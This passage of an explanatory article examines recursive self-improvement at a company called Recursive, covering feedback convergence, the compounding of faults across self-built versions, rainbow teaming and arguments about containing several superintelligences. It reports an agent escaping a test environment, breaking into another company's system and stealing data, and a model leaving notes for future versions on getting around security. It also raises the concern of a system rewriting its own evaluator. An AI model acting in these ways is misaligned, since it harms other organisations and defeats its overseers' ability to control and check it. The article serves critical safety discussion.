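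Salvaggio also doubts that a closed system could keep improving. Agents that run on the same model share its training, so their ideas tend to converge. Salvaggio compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until the feedback becomes noise. To keep improving, such a system needs varied input and a signal that can stand in for human judgement, and today's models get good signals mainly on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. The Stanford experiment supports the worry about convergence, since nearly all of a trained model's ideas became variants of the same two.

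The microphone comparison is less convincing for a system that runs experiments. When the Eureka Machine times a kernel, it gets information about the chip that didn't come from its language model. Recursive says its system also draws on open-ended algorithms, which are meant to keep finding new kinds of solution instead of perfecting one. These methods may keep the search varied, but they don't determine which measurements are worth improving, so that part of Salvaggio's objection remains strong.

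### Human oversight and Recursive's reply

The main safety worry is that a fault could pass from one version of a system to the next. People who build each version themselves can look for the fault before they continue, but if the system builds and tests its own successor, a fault in its judgement may also affect the test. Even a 2% chance per version that a serious fault gets through becomes about a 64% chance of at least one over 50 versions. If the system produces a version every day, people also have very little time to find a fault.

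Schlak describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. An agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped a protected test environment, broken into another AI company's system and stolen data, and OpenAI took several days to notice. Separately, Reuters reported that an OpenAI model had left notes for future versions on how to get around internal security. It isn't clear whether the same models were involved. Neither case was recursive self-improvement, but both show why developers can't assume that a capable research agent will stay within its limits.

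People at the largest companies share some of this concern. Clark describes a statement, signed by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence among others, that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. But the organisers of an academic workshop on RSI hardly mentioned safety in their proposal, according to Foom. One organiser replied that the field was at an early stage and that safety research would be very welcome.

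Clune gives Recursive's fullest reply in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. Clune calls the risks tremendous but expects the benefits, such as cures for diseases, to outweigh them. Clune also believes that someone will inevitably build self-improving AI, and that people who care about safety should therefore be among those who do. Even if that is right, a company that brings the technology forward by two years leaves everyone two fewer years to make it safe, which Clune's essay doesn't address.

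Clune argues more specifically that open-ended methods can make AI safer. In rainbow teaming, which co-founder Tim Rocktäschel helped develop, one AI repeatedly tries to make another produce harmful output, using as many different approaches as it can find. Developers then train the second AI to resist those attacks. Socher says all the major laboratories now use rainbow teaming. The method can try far more attacks than human testers, but it finds only failures that the attacking AI can produce and the evaluator can recognise. If a self-improving system also rewrote its evaluator, people would need a separate check that the system couldn't change.

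Socher has also argued, in an interview with Thought Economics, that having several superintelligences would push the risk of catastrophe towards zero. His argument depends on whether the others could stop one that became dangerous. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 10% chance of becoming dangerous. If any safe system could contain the dangerous ones, a catastrophe would require all five to become dangerous, a chance of 1 in 100,000. If one dangerous system were enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance would be 41%. Systems built with similar methods might also share a fault, so their failures might not be independent.

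Clune promises that Recursive will prioritise safety and expand that work "as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful. In the essay, he doesn't say what would trigger the expansion, or which parts of the Eureka Machine the system may change without human approval.
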